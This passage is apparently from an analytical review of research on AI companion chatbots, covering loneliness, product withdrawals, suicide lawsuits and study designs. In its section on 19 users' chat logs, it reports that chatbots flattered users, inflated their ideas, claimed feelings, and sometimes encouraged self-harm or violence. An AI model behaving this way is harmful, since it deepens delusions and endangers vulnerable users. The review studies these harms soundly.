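### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether using AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts such use. They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year, and 979 completed every survey. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, explains that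 this included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and greater use also predicted more isolation four months later. Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He cautioned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other things could be changing in people's lives.

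The second result appeared only when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn's explanation is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves and so harder to shift. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, and a result found on only one of two measures needs to be replicated.

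Folk and Dunn present their findings as changes over time, comparing each person with her own usual level. This can rule out lasting traits such as shyness as the explanation, but not events. They asked about several events, including moving home, breakups and becoming a parent. Breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link. A close friend drifting away, or the start of a depressive episode, could still make someone lonelier and also lead her to use a chatbot.

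### Whether companions replace time with people

Zhang and colleagues tested a more specific explanation of harm, that companion chatbots take up time users would otherwise spend with other people. They surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, how much users relied on chatbots for companionship, and how freely users felt they could confide in them. The well-being score was the average of answers to six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

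Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. People whose current use was one SD more intense than average scored about 0.08 SD lower on well-being. Early heavy users also tended to remain heavy users, with a coefficient of 0.42. Zhang's team multiplied the two figures to get −0.03, the indirect association between early use and later well-being through continued use.

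The −0.08 figure links chatbot use and well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which came first, even though the surveys were a year apart. The researchers also did not test whether unhappy users later used chatbots more, a pattern Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures.

Based on the figures Zhang and colleagues report, less time with people in person accounts for roughly 30% of the association between intensity and lower well-being, although their abstract says it "mainly explained" the lower well-being. Users one SD higher in intensity spent 0.17 SD less time with people in person, and each SD of that time went with 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these gives about −0.02, while −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for time with people. The remainder was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.074), but that doesn't mean it was zero.

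They also asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so their data can't show whether users began seeing fewer people after they started using Character.AI or had always seen few.

An unmeasured confounder could produce the same pattern. The random-intercept model needs at least three surveys, and this study had two, so lasting differences between people remain in the results. Social anxiety, for example, might lead someone to avoid company, talk to chatbots more and feel worse. In the simplest case, a trait that correlated at 0.41 with chatbot use and −0.41 with in-person time would produce the entire −0.17, even if chatbot use didn't reduce in-person time at all. A single trait would need to have that strong an influence, but two unrelated traits could produce the same result if each correlated at 0.29 with chatbot use and −0.29 with in-person time.

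Zhang's team did test their result against a different problem, the lack of data on use between the surveys. They simulated that use by blending the two measurements and adding random error. The association between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. We would expect this weakening if recent use matters most, but also if a bad month just before the second survey had raised people's use and lowered their mood.

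Another problem is that 63% of the original users did not return, often because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Happier users and heavier users were both less likely to come back. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully replace the missing answers.

The trial by Zhao's team provides better evidence that AI can displace human contact, because its participants saw people more often after giving up AI assistants. But chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated.

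### How quickly people bond with a new chatbot

Some users become attached without intending to. In Zhang's study, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for users' original motives.

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the early weeks of a relationship more closely in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain new chatbot, called Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. At first these participants rated Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week the two sets of ratings began to converge.

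Participants' views of their own companion strongly predicted their views of Study Bot, so part of the bond seems to come from the person rather than the product. This is a reason for caution about any survey that compares strongly attached users with others, because people who bond easily with chatbots may also differ in how lonely or trusting they are.

The researchers propose that a user's idea of what the chatbot is shapes her sense of having a relationship with it, which leads her to engage more and become attached. They first tested this with a survey taken at one time, which can't establish that order. Someone who is already attached may come to see the chatbot as more capable, or one personality trait may raise her scores on every measure.

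The study followed the same people through weekly sessions and largely fixed the amount of contact in advance. But everyone used Study Bot, so the ratings might have converged partly because participants got used to the questionnaire. The study measured the strength of the bond and signs of dependence, not loneliness or general well-being, so it shows that attachment can begin within weeks but not whether it benefits people.

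### Different types of user

An average across all companion users may hide large differences in how people fare. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who used AI socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT as their companion. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar combinations of answers. The answers covered how useful people found the AI, how enriching the conversations felt, how in step with them the conversations felt, whether they thought the AI had feelings, and how far they saw it as part of themselves.

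They settled on five profiles. The table gives average scores from 1 to 7. "Relatedness" is how close and cared for people felt as a result of talking to the AI.

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian (least attached) | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
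| Intimate-bonded (most attached) | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, roughly the opposite of what Zhang's results suggest. A close bond with an AI may relieve loneliness, or people with good friendships may find it easier to enjoy such a bond. The loneliness questions may also explain some of the difference. One asked whether people lacked companionship, and someone who regards her chatbot as a partner could truthfully answer no even if she saw nobody all week.

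Profiles explained only 4% of the variance in loneliness, compared with 34% for relatedness. The most attached group had only about 30 people. When Sahandi and Banks compared loneliness between every pair of profiles, three of the ten differences were statistically significant. The simplest correction for making ten comparisons would have left two, both involving the most attached group.

Sahandi and Banks derived the groups from the data. A standard criterion for choosing the number of profiles pointed to six, but they kept five because the sixth split existing groups without adding a distinct pattern. That judgement is reasonable, though another team might have chosen differently. Sahandi and Banks list eight earlier studies of how people relate to chatbots and other devices, which found between two and seven types. They conclude that their own profiles lie along a continuum. If so, the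 boundaries are a little like those between short, medium and tall people, and could fall elsewhere in a new sample.

As with the trials of quitting social media, subgroup differences found after the fact may be due to chance. Researchers could run a stricter test by specifying the five profiles and the predicted differences in loneliness in advance, then checking them in new people. The original project included a second sample of 249 users, which Sahandi and Banks left out because it was smaller. That sample could serve as a first check if those users answered the same questions.

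Studies disagree on whether isolated people who use AI companions are better or worse off. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes earlier research from the group behind the Character.AI study, in which users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among those with less human contact. Differences in age, country or the outcome measured could explain the disagreement. Because neither study followed people over time, there is little evidence here for a policy that steers isolated people towards companions or away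 from them.

### When companies change or withdraw a companion

Other researchers have made use of sudden product changes, which users do not choose. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026. Half came about at least partly for reasons of safety or compliance with rules, and 11 for commercial reasons. Four of them show how much the changes varied:

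| Product | What users lost | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play, without prior notice | The same companion for other conversation |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-4o, a model that some users described as a friend | ChatGPT with a newer model, GPT-5 |
| Character.AI, late 2025 | Open-ended chat for under-18s, after a limit of two hours a day | Open-ended chat for adults |
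| Soulmate | The whole service, with about a week's notice | Nothing |

Nineteen of the events had a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. The researchers collected more than 7 million posts and comments from Reddit forums devoted to the products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software classified each post or comment by whether its wording suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. It also scored how positive and how emotionally intense the language of grief was.

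The researchers then used an interrupted time series, which projects a forum's earlier trend forward and compares the projection with what people wrote. They adjusted the projection using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If a frightening news story made people all over Reddit more anxious, posts on the film forum should become more anxious too. But none of these forums consisted of people whose AI companions had stayed the same, so the adjustment can't account for anything else that affected only companion users that week.

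After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%. The researchers kept it because their rule limits how often results point in the wrong direction and does not require the interval to exclude zero. They found no clear average change in depression or loneliness at the start of an event.

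Users seemed to react worse to some changes than to others. Measured against the forum's earlier trend, the odds of suicidal expression were 46% higher after a company removed something that users relied on for the relationship than after other changes. The odds of loneliness, measured the same way, were 49% higher when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations, than when it did. These comparisons rest on only 19 events, which differed in many other ways. Users also expressed grief in more positive words after the changes that disrupted relationships most, perhaps because they were writing fondly about what they had lost.

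The averages probably overstate the effect of a typical product change, because Do and colleagues included a change only if it completely cut off users' access to a companion or if they found evidence that it had upset people.

### What a rise in distressed posts can mean

The share of anxious posts can rise without anyone becoming more anxious. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a day, of which 50 express anxiety. If a product change draws 100 extra posts from members who rarely write, and 10 of those are anxious, the share rises from 5% to 5.5%. The odds that a post is anxious rise by almost 10%, close to the average that Do's team found. Yet the 10 people who wrote the extra anxious posts may have been just as anxious before the change.

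The software also makes mistakes, and in earlier tests the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. Suppose 20 posts in 1,000 express suicidal thoughts, and the software misclassifies 10% of those posts and 10% of the rest. It would correctly flag 18 of the 20, but also wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. If the error rate stayed constant, these errors would make a real rise harder to see. But the rate could change when a companion disappears, because people use different words. Someone who writes that the company "killed" her companion could be flagged without being suicidal.

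Analyzing whole forums also makes it harder to tell which users a product change affected. Character.AI's restriction applied only to under-18s, and adults who kept their access could go on posting in the same forums. If some teenagers left, the mix of people posting would have changed too.

The distress could still have been real. When Soulmate closed, Jaime Banks, who later co-wrote the profile analysis, collected written answers from 58 users. Most described a real loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found mourning and worse mental health after Replika removed erotic role-play, even though users could still talk to the companion.

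### Why grief doesn't show whether the companion was good

Distress after losing a companion is good evidence of attachment. To learn whether having the companion was good for someone, though, we need to know how she would have felt if she had never had one. The table shows invented well-being scores for two users:

| | Without ever having a companion | With the companion | Two weeks after losing it |
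|---|---|---|---|
| Companion helps her | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Companion harms her | 50 | 45 | 35 |

Both users' scores drop by 10 points when the service closes, so a researcher who sees only the last two columns can't tell the users apart. People grieve for partners who treated them badly as well as for kind friends.

A longer follow-up might help, since two weeks is too short to see where each woman ends up. If both eventually returned to 50, the first would be worse off than she was with her companion and the second better off. Even a year might not be enough if the companion had a lasting effect, such as helping a shy user make friends or causing another to lose touch with her friends.

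The grief still matters to anyone deciding whether to restrict these products, because a sudden withdrawal can hurt people even if they would have been better off never starting. How a company withdraws a product may also matter. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an AI interaction would end, with a larger effect among those who were more attached.

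### Comparing companion users with similar people

An earlier study led by Yunhao Yuan, who also worked on the disruption analysis, examined companion use rather than the loss of a companion. According to Do and colleagues, Yuan's team combined interviews with a quasi-experimental analysis of public social media posts, which imitates an experiment without assigning anyone at random. They used statistical matching, which looks for people who seemed similar beforehand, and difference-in-differences, the method Braghieri's team used to study Facebook's arrival at colleges.

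Several kinds of distressed expression increased in companion users' posts. In the interviews, users said they felt emotionally validated and could rehearse social situations. The same person might value her conversations with Replika and still write more about being lonely.

This design comes closer than the disruption study to testing whether companions are good or bad for people, but it depends on what the researchers can match. Two people may write similar posts in January. If one loses her job in February and turns to a companion, her posts may become gloomier than the other's even if the companion is helping. The matching would not account for the job loss unless she had written about it.

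People who post about their companions are also a skewed sample of those who use them. Joining a Replika forum suggests more interest than most users have, and those who post there are probably more involved still. People have more reason to post about a bad experience or a strong attachment than about an uneventful month. When researchers analyse posts instead of people, they also count frequent posters many times. Users who deleted the app after a dull week, or who stopped needing it after it helped them through a bad winter, may never appear in the data.

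## Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots

The trials and surveys of chatbot users measure average changes in loneliness and mood. They can't show whether chatbots contribute to suicides, which are so rare that none of the trials was likely to include one. Most of the evidence on suicides and delusions so far comes from individual cases.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Research on social media had the same gap. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after viewing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide online. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded the inquest in September 2022. According to the Good Law Project, a campaign group, he thought it would be unsafe to record her death as a suicide. He instead attributed it to self-harm while she was depressed and badly affected by what she had seen online.

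Instagram's and Pinterest's algorithms had selected some of that content without her asking for it. BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict* reports Walker's finding that the material "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". That wording doesn't mean the material was the only cause, or even the main one. His full remarks, in Inverness Courier's *Molly Russell inquest*, also describe how Molly became depressed and how this worsened into a depressive illness.

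Twenge and Haidt's team published their re-analysis of the teenage surveys in the same year. But Walker could not have reached a decision from either side's coefficients, just as average effects couldn't settle Kaley's case in Los Angeles.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

American courts now face similar questions about chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been having sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several other families' cases. The terms were not public, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement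 or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury has therefore decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and later told it that he was thinking about suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that it gave him information that could help him harm himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

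The Raine case was still unresolved in late 2026. It appears in a court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which concerns whether one judge should handle California's ChatGPT lawsuits together. By December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A main legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI argues that the strict rules on defective products don't apply to services.

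State attorneys general have sued OpenAI too, filing eight cases on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe without good grounds. They could win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### Judging cause in a single case

To judge whether a chatbot contributed to a person's death, a court can start with when the person's suicidal thoughts began. In its defence, OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). If that is right, ChatGPT did not start those thoughts, but it could still have made them worse or affected what he did about them.

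The content of the conversations is better evidence. A transcript records both sides, so courts have far more to go on than Walker had about Molly's thoughts. But people can summarise a transcript selectively. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be accurate, but we can't conclude much from either. Fortune's count doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. OpenAI's count doesn't rule out a reply that encouraged him, which a hundred good replies would not make up for.

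Other causes, such as an existing illness or a breakup, don't rule out that the chatbot contributed. Molly was depressed, and Walker still found that online content had played a part. A history of depression may even make someone more sensitive to what they read.

The hardest judgement is what would have happened to Adam otherwise, which depends on whether the alternative is no chatbot or one that responded differently. A claim about a defective product mainly concerns what would have happened with a differently designed one, as did the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube. Parents deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT need to know what would happen without a chatbot.

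Doctors can sometimes use a test from drug safety to judge whether a chatbot contributed to a patient's delusions. If a patient's symptoms fade when she stops taking a drug and return when she takes it again, the drug is a likely cause. A psychiatrist could look for the same pattern in someone who stops and restarts using a chatbot. But a patient may stop because she is already recovering, or start treatment in the same week, and nobody could ethically ask her to restart as a test.

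### Case reports and 19 people's chat logs

Psychiatrists have begun to publish such cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a case study by Pierre and colleagues of one person's delusional experience with a chatbot, and a review by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Neither team analysed patients' transcripts, which Moore's team set out to do.

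Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 died by suicide. Some logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and others through a survey the researchers advertised. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

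The researchers read samples from the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". An AI model then applied the codes to every message. To check the model's accuracy, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, and its labels matched the researchers' majority label 78% of the time.

The chatbot flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of its messages. In 37.5% it attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, for example by treating a remark as the basis of a multibillion-dollar invention, and in 21.2% it implied that it had feelings or consciousness. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and claims that the AI was sentient each appeared in about half the logs.

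The researchers checked every message that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the 82 messages about hurting other people. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. These are serious failures whether or not they caused harm, because a company can reasonably be expected to prevent such replies.

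It is harder to tell whether the chatbots caused the delusions. Conversations tended to go on more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also write more and prompt more affection from the chatbot. Moore and colleagues accept that their results are correlations.

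The fact that so many of the delusions were about AI is also weak evidence that chatbots caused them, because patients have long built the technology of their time into their delusions. Moore's team cite a 1919 paper about people with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine", which some thought was connected to their beds by invisible wires. Someone who would have become psychotic anyway might now have delusions about ChatGPT.

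The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. If chatbots also flatter contented users in 70% of messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm, though it might still be dangerous to a vulnerable minority. To find out, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of similar people who talked to the same models for as long and stayed well.

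### Why a collection of cases can't give a rate

Calculating a rate requires a complete count of cases and a count of the people who could have been affected. Moore's 19 participants volunteered, some after seeing news coverage or joining a support group, so nobody knows what share of all such cases they represent. The same is true of lawsuits, because their number depends on how many families find the transcripts and a lawyer. It could rise quickly after a well-publicised case even if deaths were falling.

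Some deaths will also follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. Suppose a product has 100 million users, of whom 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide each year without it. If the product has no effect, 10,000 of its users will still die by suicide in a year. Many of them will have used it in their last weeks, and some will have told it how they felt. A reporter could therefore find hundreds of distressing transcripts even if the product had caused none of these deaths. What the chatbot wrote in a transcript might still show that it contributed to a death.

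### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI can count ChatGPT's users, which outside researchers can't. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 1,500 and 700 people per million weekly users, with some overlap.

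These estimates describe the people who talk to ChatGPT and don't measure its effect on them. If 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide in a given week, the number without ChatGPT might have been 1,200, in which case the product did harm, or 1,800, in which case it helped. OpenAI would report 0.15% either way. The figure could even rise because of an improvement, if people who had told nobody about their plans came to trust the chatbot enough to mention them.

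The estimates also contain errors that are hard to avoid when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms in order to catch enough of the real cases. Imagine that 1,000 of a million users are really planning suicide, and that the software detects 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people. The total is 1,500, or 0.15%, but nearly half of those flagged are not at risk and 200 who are at risk are missing. (These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. In Moore's study, the AI model marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers agreed with only 82.)

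To estimate an effect, OpenAI would need the same measure for similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Non-users have no conversations to analyze, so OpenAI could instead give both groups the same confidential questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, preferably starting before the users signed up. The groups would have to be alike in their earlier mental health, since people may turn to ChatGPT because they are in distress.

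The published estimates are more than a year old, and OpenAI warned that later ones might not be comparable, because it expected to change its methods. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could mean that fewer users are suicidal, or only that the company has tightened its definition.

### The number of people needed to detect a rare harm

Suppose that a chatbot doubles the rate of some event, such as suicide, from 10 to 20 per 100,000 people a year. A trial needs the following number of people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold:

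people per group ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups. The factor 7.84 is 2.8 squared, because the difference in risk must equal 2.8 standard errors, as in a trial of average effects. If *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.0002, each group needs 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 people, followed for a year.

Even in groups that large, researchers would expect only about 24 events without the chatbot and 47 with it. Smaller increases need far more people:

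| Events per 100,000 a year with the chatbot (10 without it) | People needed per group | Expected events, without and with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 15 | 784,000 | 78 and 118 |
| 12 | 4.3 million | 431 and 517 |

Kirk's trial of warm and cold chatbots had 2,028 participants and lasted four weeks. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to repeat that trial about 64 times to expect one suicide. The absence of suicides in such a trial is therefore no evidence that a chatbot is safe for people at risk. Many researchers also turn away suicidal volunteers, for good reasons, which makes a suicide during a trial even less likely.

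A trial can be smaller if it measures a more common outcome. If hospital visits for self-harm were ten times as frequent as suicides, a trial could detect a doubling in visits with about 23,500 people per group. That is still a large trial, and measuring visits instead of deaths assumes that whatever raises one would also raise the other.

### How drug safety deals with rare harms

Drug regulators face the same difficulty. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore keep looking for harm after a drug goes on sale.

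Drug regulators start with adverse event reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. These reports are useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for. A few reports can be nearly conclusive if the injury is very rare without the drug. Doctors became suspicious of thalidomide, a sedative, around 1960 because babies were being born with limb defects that most of them had never seen before. Suicide and psychosis have many other causes, so reports linking them to chatbots can rarely be as convincing.

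A useful report about a chatbot would include the product, model version, dates and, with permission, the transcript. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases without confirmed harm. These cases could show what usually happens after exchanges like those in the lawsuits.

Reports suggest a question, and a case-control study can test it without hundreds of thousands of participants. Researchers start with people who have had the event and compare their earlier exposure with that of similar people who haven't. In an invented example, they find 200 teenagers whom a hospital has treated after a suicide attempt, and 800 of the same age and sex whom it hasn't:

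| | Confided in a chatbot in the month before | Did not | Odds of having confided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with an attempt | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| 800 without | 160 | 640 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 0.43 / 0.25, or about 1.7. Because suicide attempts that lead to hospital treatment are uncommon, this means teenagers who confided in a chatbot were about 1.7 times as likely to make such an attempt. The design is efficient because the researchers don't have to follow a huge number of healthy people and wait for rare events.

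The result still wouldn't show that chatbots caused any attempts, since distressed teenagers may be more likely both to confide in a chatbot and to attempt suicide. A better comparison group would be teenagers with equally severe depression who hadn't attempted suicide. The researchers should also use chat records instead of parents' memories, because parents often search a child's phone for an explanation after a suicide attempt, while most other parents don't know what their children tell ChatGPT.

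Linked records can provide large numbers of people to study. In countries with national health registers, researchers can match prescriptions to hospital admissions and deaths for millions of people. Pharmacies record who receives a drug, but no register records who uses a chatbot, so OpenAI or Character.AI would have to supply the dates and amount of use. A trusted outside body could match these to health records and remove the names. Some people use several chatbots, share an account or don't log in, so the usage data would contain errors that make any difference in outcomes harder to detect. Researchers would also have to adjust for earlier illness. But they would know whether the diagnosis or the chatbot use came first, which a questionnaire often can't establish.

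### Crises that chatbots may prevent

All these methods should also look for benefits. A person who felt suicidal at 3 am, talked to a chatbot and went to bed has no reason to join a support group for victims of AI or to call a lawyer. Her case won't appear in an adverse event database either.

In a survey of 1,006 students who used the chatbot Replika, published in 2024 by Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford, 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Their reports deserve to be taken as seriously as users' reports of harm, and they have the same weaknesses. The thoughts might have passed anyway, and the survey included only Replika users, so people the chatbot had driven away or badly harmed were less likely to take part.

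Moore and colleagues also cite a randomised trial, though not one about suicide, in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built for therapy. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Participants' expectations may explain part of the difference, as they may have in the trial of the students' wellness chatbot, and a therapy chatbot may behave very differently from a companion chatbot. But treating depression could plausibly prevent some suicides.

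OpenAI tested its models' replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers. However, OpenAI chose the tests and set the standards, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Better replies are worth having, but these tests don't show how many suicides they prevented.

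Chatbots could prevent some suicides and contribute to others. Imagine a million people, of whom 100 would die by suicide in a year without chatbots. If chatbots prevented ten of those deaths and contributed to five that would not otherwise have happened, 95 people would die. A large enough study of linked records would find that chatbots reduced suicides. Five families would still have good reason to sue, and a company that fixed the replies involved in those deaths could bring the number down to 90.

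## Study designs that could answer the open questions about chatbots

Case-control studies and linked health records are well suited to studying suicide and other rare harms. Everyday effects, such as whether a companion chatbot makes its users lonelier, need other designs. In 2025, two groups of researchers with long experience of the social media dispute published advice on doing better with AI, but they disagree about how much evidence should come before action.

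### How much evidence should come before action

*From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025; senior author Andrew Przybylski) examined 25 prominent reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews rated the quality of the studies they covered, but only four used those ratings when presenting their main findings. The paper recommends that researchers draw causal diagrams, record what young people do with AI instead of counting hours, and keep "living" reviews that they update as new studies appear.

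A causal diagram is a drawing with arrows from causes to effects. For a companion chatbot, a researcher might draw one arrow from a breakup to chatbot use and another from the breakup to loneliness. The breakup is then a confounder, and she should control for it. If she also thinks chatbot use leads people to see their friends less, which makes them lonelier, then time with friends is a mediator and she should not control for it. A critic can use the diagram to point to the arrow he disputes before either of them has seen a result, although the diagram doesn't prove that she is right.

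Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, worry more about delay. Nathan Matias runs a Cornell University laboratory that studies technology's effects on the public. They propose a standard called minimum viable evidence, which would let researchers and officials start testing remedies before anyone has proved that a product causes harm. According to the University of Cambridge, panels of experts, affected people or members of the public could set the threshold. The panels would lower it for a company that obstructed outside research and kept its own safety tests secret.

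Orben and Matias also want public registers where people can report harm quickly. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes one version, a list on which possible harms would move up, down or off as evidence came in. The list would help researchers decide what to study first, but being listed would not confirm that a harm was real.

Mansfield and colleagues think that rules based on thin evidence can do damage, and they oppose blanket limits on age, time or features. They expect researchers to start with interviews and observational data, then use these to design large trials. Orben and Matias want to test remedies while that early work continues. But in Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben asks for a lower threshold to "start testing interventions", which is a more modest demand than imposing them on everyone. Both groups could support a trial of break reminders for teenagers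 that started next month. They would more likely disagree about a law, prompted by a few alarming cases, that required the reminders everywhere.

Orben and Matias have the better argument about trials. The main reason to test early is that everyone who uses the product later can benefit from the result. A trial's small size is not a sufficient reason, because testing a remedy on 1,000 children wastes less than a national rule if the remedy is useless, but also prevents less harm if it works.

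Their penalty for secretive companies is harder to judge. A company's refusal to share data doesn't show that its chatbot is dangerous, but a lower threshold for companies that refuse would remove one reason to do so. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the related argument that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks of AI.

The designs below would let researchers learn from a change while making it:

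| Question | People | Comparison | Main outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does starting to use a companion help or harm? | Adults who have never used one | Free access now or in six months | Loneliness | Six months |
| Which features matter? | Adults who already use the product | Memory, warmth, agreement and break reminders, each on or off at random | Loneliness and satisfaction with friends | Three months |
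| Who is affected? | Users who share their chat records | The same person's heavier and lighter months | Loneliness and depression, every month | One year |
| What do age limits do? | Children below the age limit | Regions with the limit and regions still waiting for it | Distress and hospital treatment for self-harm | Two years |

### Offering a companion to people who have never had one

Researchers can give people free access to a companion chatbot, though they can't make anyone befriend it. In a trial, they would recruit adults who have never used one and might like to try it. A random half would get a subscription immediately, and the rest would get one six months later. Just before the second group got access, the researchers would compare the two groups' loneliness.

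A study that offers people a companion chatbot leaves them free to use it as they like. Guingrich and Graziano instead assigned people to chat with Replika every day, and asked them not to tell it anything sensitive or identifying. That was a sensible precaution, but a companion's greatest benefits and greatest harms may both come from confiding in it.

The drawback is that many people will ignore the offer. If 45% of those offered a companion start using one, and 5% of the waiting group find one themselves, the offer raises uptake by 40 percentage points. If using a companion changes a person's loneliness by 0.2 SD, the difference between the whole groups is only 0.40 × 0.2, or 0.08 SD.

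The formula used earlier for a two-group trial, before rounding, gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference:

people per group = 2 × 2.8² / 0.08² = 2,450

The number rises steeply as uptake falls:

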